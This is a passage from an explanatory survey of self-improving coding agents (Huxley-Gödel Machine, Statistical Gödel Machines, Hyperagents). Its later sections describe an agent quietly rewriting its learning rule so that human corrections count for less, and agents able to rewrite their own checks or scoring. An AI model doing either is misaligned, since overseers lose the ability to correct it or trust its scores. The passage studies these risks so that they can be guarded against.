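CMP is closer to expected future reward than a benchmark score is, because it counts how well an agent's descendants perform. An agent that solves few tasks today may have a high CMP if it is good at producing better agents.

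Nobody can calculate CMP exactly while the search is still running. The Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it from the tests it has already run:

estimated CMP(a) = successes in the clade / (successes + failures in the clade)

Suppose agent A has solved 30 of 50 tasks, and its two children have solved 20 and 22 of 50. Its estimated CMP is 72/150 = 48%. Agent B has solved 20 of 50, but its children have solved 30 and 34, so its estimated CMP is 84/150 = 56%. A rule based on the agents' own scores would favour A as the next parent, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine favours B.

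The estimate is an average, although CMP is defined by the best descendant. Ten weak children would lower an agent's estimate even if the eleventh were the best agent in the tree. To reduce this problem, the system gives more tests to agents that are doing well, so they count for more in the average. This helps less with new agents, because an agent without children has only its own results, and its estimated CMP is just its benchmark score.

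The system chooses a parent with a form of Thompson sampling. It draws a random but plausible success rate for each clade and picks the agent with the highest draw. The draws vary more for clades with few tests, so agents from those clades are sometimes picked despite the limited evidence, and they vary less as the budget runs out. At each step, the system creates another agent if the number of agents is no higher than N^0.6, where N is the number of tests so far, and otherwise runs one more test on an existing agent. Under this rule, 800 tests allow about 55 agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead tests every child immediately, so it may run many tests on a failure before returning to a promising older agent.

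### What the link to the Gödel machine assumes

Wang and colleagues prove that, in a restricted setting, exact knowledge of CMP would be enough to implement a Gödel machine. This is their Theorem 1. It rests on their Assumption 1, which has four parts:

- Only the final agent's performance counts, and there is no reward before the search ends.
- Trials are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task does not depend on when it runs or on what happened before.
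- Proofs use up none of the budget.
- Every self-modification costs exactly one unit of the budget.

In this setting, the Gödel machine chooses between a parent and its child, given the remaining budget. If it accepts the child, the child becomes the next parent. Otherwise, the old parent produces another child. When the budget runs out, the machine returns one of the last two agents. It can never go back to an earlier one, so the agent it returns must belong to the clade of the agent it chooses now. The value of choosing an agent is therefore the expected score of the final agent from its clade, which is the agent's CMP adapted to this setting. Given this value for both parent and child, the machine could pick the agent with the higher value, keeping the parent in a tie, without searching for a proof.

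The assumption removes most of what distinguished Schmidhuber's measure. An earlier version of the same paper, *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025), acknowledges that Schmidhuber's analysis accounts for the agent having a single life and for proof searches taking time away from earning reward.

Pauses are harmless if there is no reward before the end. If the rewrite in the running example took 50 steps instead of 10, it would bring 50 × 1.2 = 60 over the remaining 100 steps, compared with 100 for the old program. An agent using Schmidhuber's sum would therefore reject the rewrite, while one using an objective that depends only on the final program would accept it, because 1.2 per step is better than 1.

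Repeatable trials remove the difficulty that led Schmidhuber to use proofs. A developer can reset the test environment and run both programs from the same starting point, as often as the budget allows. If proofs take no time, deliberating no longer conflicts with earning reward, so even the enormous set-up phase of AIXI(t,l) would not delay the agent. If every modification counts as one unit, however long it takes, making later rewrites faster has no benefit.

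The formal version of the theorem also gives the prover a complete set of axioms and full knowledge of the utility function, so every real improvement can be proved.

The remaining problem is much easier, but it resembles that of a developer who tests many versions of a coding agent before releasing one. A poor version wastes only computing time. The theorem would be less relevant to an agent that rewrites itself while running a factory, where even a few hours of poor performance matter. Even for the developer, the theorem assumes that the machine has exact CMP values. The Huxley-Gödel Machine only estimates CMP, so no guarantee like the Global Optimality Theorem applies to the choices it actually makes.

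### How well does the estimate work?

Wang and colleagues tested the estimate by comparing each agent's selection score with the best result that any of its descendants later achieved. They did this for the Huxley-Gödel Machine, the Darwin Gödel Machine and a third system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which always edits the best agent found so far. When they calculated the Huxley-Gödel Machine's estimate, they left out the agent's own results and the branch that contained its best descendant, so that the estimate would not include the result it was supposed to predict.

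The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is no linear relationship. In the weighted figures, scores based on more tests count more.

| Selection score | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
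| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

The clade-based estimate has the highest correlation in every column. On SWE-bench, however, most of its lead depends on the weighting. Without weighting, its correlation is 0.512 and SICA's is 0.444. Each method's correlation also appears to come from the tree that method grew, so differences between the trees may explain part of the result.

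In a second comparison, all three systems started from the same agent and had a budget of 800 tests. SICA broke down on SWE-bench after 360 tests.

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

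The two Gödel machines' agents solved 34 and 32 tasks on SWE-bench. Suppose their results differed on only two tasks, both solved by the better agent. If the agents were equally good, that particular agent would still be the one to solve both a quarter of the time. The reduction in computing time is much larger, but part of it comes from running edits and tests in parallel, which is separate from CMP.

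A longer run with 8,000 tests used all 500 SWE-bench Verified problems and raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. The score also rose from 34.8% to 40.1% on 207 problems that the search had not used, taken from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite. SWE-agent, a leading agent designed by people, solved 39.6% of these with the same language model, one problem fewer. Wang and colleagues use "human-level" to mean that the search matched human designers of coding agents, not human programmers.

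Once selected, a parent still has to make a good edit. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) keeps the clade-based selection rule but gives the parent more evidence. Earlier systems showed the parent the log of one failure. This system can show it two of its own runs on different tasks, or another agent's run on the same task. If any of five parts of the program could have caused one failure, and only two of those parts are shared by a second failure, the parent has fewer parts to examine. On Polyglot, this raised the score of a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 50.8% to 93.3%. The gain is far larger than those in the table, but it can't be compared with them directly because the model is different.

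### Can the benchmark bear the weight?

All these systems try to raise their benchmark scores, so errors in the benchmark distort their measure of improvement. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the benchmark, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. They also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

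Faulty tests lower the scores of all agents, so they don't automatically favour a rewritten agent over its parent. But an edit that happens to satisfy a faulty test raises the score even if it doesn't make the agent better at coding. The language model may also have been trained on the problems. It is usually the same model before and after a rewrite, so memorisation alone cannot explain a gain, but a rewrite might raise the score by helping the model recall a solution instead of working one out.

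Results on other benchmarks make this less likely to be the whole explanation. After evolving on SWE-bench, the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent scored twice as high on Polyglot as the original agent. Wang and colleagues' agent solved 27.0% of the problems in SWE-bench-Live, which are more recent, against a previous best of 24.7%. But they used a newer language model for this test, so the result doesn't show how much the agent's design contributed.

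### A limit on the chance of a bad rewrite

An agent that tests many rewrites will eventually accept a useless one by luck. Even if each test passes only 5% of useless rewrites, an agent that independently tests ten of them has about a 40% chance of accepting at least one. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) propose a way to keep the overall chance of accepting a useless rewrite below a fixed limit δ, however long the agent runs.

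Before each test, the system freezes the candidate and the current program. It then runs both on the same fresh examples and accepts the candidate only if the evidence meets a strict threshold. The k-th test may have a false-acceptance chance of at most α(k), and these chances must add up to no more than δ. One suitable choice is

α(k) = δ / (k(k + 1))

With δ = 0.05, the first test gets 0.025, the second about 0.0083 and the third about 0.0042. The infinite series sums to exactly 0.05. The chance of at least one false acceptance can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it stays at or below 5%, even if earlier decisions influence which candidates come later. If the objective never changes, there is at least a 95% chance that all accepted rewrites are real improvements.

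This guarantee is much weaker than the Gödel machine's. The certificate compares a candidate with the current program on one fixed objective and leaves out what continued search might bring. It would allow the rewrite worth 108 in the running example even if five more steps of search led to one worth 124. It also doesn't guarantee that the system will ever find an improvement, since a system that rejects every candidate still satisfies the limit.

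The certificate applies only to what the system tested. If a new training method produces a better model, a certificate for that model doesn't show that the method will produce another good one. To certify the method, the system would have to run it repeatedly.

Strict thresholds also require a lot of evidence. For one simple test, Wu and colleagues give a number of paired examples that is enough to accept a true gain of μ with a probability of at least 1 − β:

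n > (2/μ²) × ( √ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β) )²

If the candidate scores ten percentage points higher and the designer wants a 90% chance of detecting the gain, the first test needs about 2,400 examples and the tenth about 3,700. For a gain of one point, the first test would need about 236,000. Other kinds of test may need fewer, but the comparison of coding agents above used 60 tasks.

Wu and colleagues measured the trade-off in simulations. In one, the system adjusted the settings of a numerical calculation over 40 rounds. When it accepted any candidate that looked better in a quick check, it accepted at least one false improvement in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. With the certificate, it accepted none, and its final success rate was 77.7% instead of 75.8%, but it used almost nine times as many examples. Under a stricter accuracy requirement, the quick check led to no mistakes either, and the extra testing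 brought no benefit.

A more ordinary rule, which tests each candidate at the 5% level and sets no overall limit on mistakes, often did as well or better. In a second set of simulations, it wrongly accepted rewrites in 3.4% to 4.0% of runs, compared with 0.15% to 0.2% for the certificate. Nearly all the additional mistakes were rewrites with no effect, which did little harm. The certificate's stricter threshold also rejected more good rewrites, so its final performance was lower. An overall limit is most valuable when a single bad rewrite could do great damage, and these simulations contained few such rewrites.

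Wu and colleagues also tried the procedure on a real image classifier. The first candidate, trained with a lower learning rate, was right about 11.9 percentage points more often on 25,000 fresh draws, and the system adopted it. The next candidate had looked 0.4 points better during development, but on fresh draws it won 401 comparisons and lost 405, so the system kept the current model. This shows the procedure can run from start to finish, but two decisions are far too few to check the error rate.

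A permanent limit on mistakes may also end improvement. Wu and colleagues prove that if the strength of the evidence from any one test is bounded, the expected number of acceptances over an endless run is finite. The threshold eventually becomes too strict for any candidate to meet. A system can avoid this by collecting more evidence as it goes.

### Rewrites that destroy the ability to learn

A rewrite can pass its test and still make the agent worse at learning from later experience. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study when this happens. Their agent uses examples to learn a rule, such as one for identifying spam emails, and can also change the family of rules it chooses from.

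The danger is a family of rules that is too flexible. The standard measure of flexibility, the VC dimension, is the size of the largest set of examples for which, however they are labeled, some rule in the family gets every label right. Rules of the form "everything above this number is positive" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give a single point either label but can't label the lower of two points positive and the higher one negative. A family with a VC dimension of 10 can fit some set of ten examples even if the labels are random, so a perfect fit to those ten is no evidence that the rule will label an eleventh correctly.

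Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that a self-modifying agent keeps a general guarantee of learning if and only if all the rules it could reach, taken together, have a finite VC dimension. The guarantee is that with enough examples the agent will probably find a rule nearly as good as the best one available, whatever process produces the examples. A finite VC dimension for each version of the agent isn't enough, because the agent could pass through an endless series of simple families of rules that together contain every possible rule.

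In the main illustration, the agent uses polynomials to separate positive from negative numbers on a line, and may raise the degree by one whenever that increases its utility. A higher degree never fits the current examples worse, because the agent can always set the new coefficient to zero. If raising the degree keeps increasing the utility and nothing limits the degree, each step appears to be an improvement, but the guarantee no longer holds.

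The proof that such an agent will destroy its own ability to learn needs strong assumptions. A more flexible version must always be available, the utility function must include a direct bonus for flexibility, and the agent must accept any edit that it can prove will immediately raise its utility. Few designers would add such a bonus on purpose. Expected future reward is a better measure in this respect because it includes the reward an agent would later miss if it lost its ability to learn. But the agent would have to foresee that loss, which it can't do from a benchmark score.

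The remedy is a pair of conditions, called gates in the paper. The agent may adopt a new version only if its rules stay within a family whose flexibility the designer limited in advance, and only if its error on separate validation data is lower by at least 2ε + τ. ε is the largest likely gap between measured and true error, and τ is the smallest improvement worth having. The factor of 2 allows for the old version's measured error being too high and the new one's too low. With ε = 3% and τ = 2%, measured error has to fall by 8 percentage points, and true error then very probably falls by at least 2. If true error starts at 30% and the best rule in the permitted family has an error of 10%, the agent can make at most ten such changes.

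Both this remedy and the certificate of Wu and colleagues work only if the agent can't rewrite the part that does the checking. The Gödel machine was supposed to avoid such fixed supervisors. Wang, Dorchen and Jin acknowledge that they have not solved this problem. They suggest that the designer make the gates unchangeable, enforce them from outside, or require each change to the gates to preserve the same limit.

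A later paper by Wang, Dorchen and Jin, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), applies the idea to correction by people. Suppose an agent learns from both task reward and human feedback, and gradually rewrites its learning rule so that human feedback counts for less. It may go on doing its task well and pass every test of its present behaviour, while each correction changes it less than the one before. To detect this, a developer would have to test how the agent responds to new corrections as well as how it behaves now.

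### Rewriting the way improvements are made

The Darwin Gödel Machine also has a part that no agent can change, a procedure written by its designers that turns each parent's test results into an instruction for the next edit. The system can still get better at improving itself because its tasks and its edits both involve coding. If the task were writing poetry, getting better at it would not necessarily make an agent better at programming.

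Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is a single editable program with one part that performs the task and another that rewrites the whole program, including its own code. The archive and the testing work much as before.

On Polyglot, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. Their results differed on two other tasks, which were predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and writing reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, the robot had to walk forward, but in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible. The table gives the median scores over five runs on test tasks that the search had not used.

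| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed rewriting part | 0.0 | 0.213 |

Hyperagents did much better when they could edit the part that does the rewriting. Their lead over the version people had adapted to each task was not statistically significant, so the safest reading is that they automated work that had otherwise taken human engineering. The starting score of 0.0 in paper review also exaggerates the gain. The first agent failed because it gave its answers in the wrong format, not because its language model lacked knowledge about papers.

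Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then measured the ability to improve separately from the ability to do the task. Their measure, improvement@k, is the gain in test score from a starting agent to the best of up to k new agents that a given rewriting part produces. The rewriting part stays fixed during the measurement. Like CMP, improvement@k scores a program by what it produces, but it tests this directly in a new run.

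The researchers tested the rewriting parts on grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems, a task that was not used during the search. In 50 attempts, the original rewriting part produced a median improvement of zero. Rewriting parts that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards produced large improvements. They had gained, among other things, a lasting memory of earlier attempts and a way to track performance over time, both of which are useful for any task. Rewriting parts from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine produced little or no improvement.

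Zhang, Zhao and colleagues don't claim that improvement will speed up without limit. Their experiments kept the tasks and the language model fixed. The hyperagents also couldn't change how the system scored them or, in the main experiments, how it chose parents. Unlike a Gödel machine, a hyperagent doesn't have to prove that a rewrite is an improvement, so if it could edit its own scoring, the system would have no independent way to tell whether a higher score came from a better agent or from more generous scoring.
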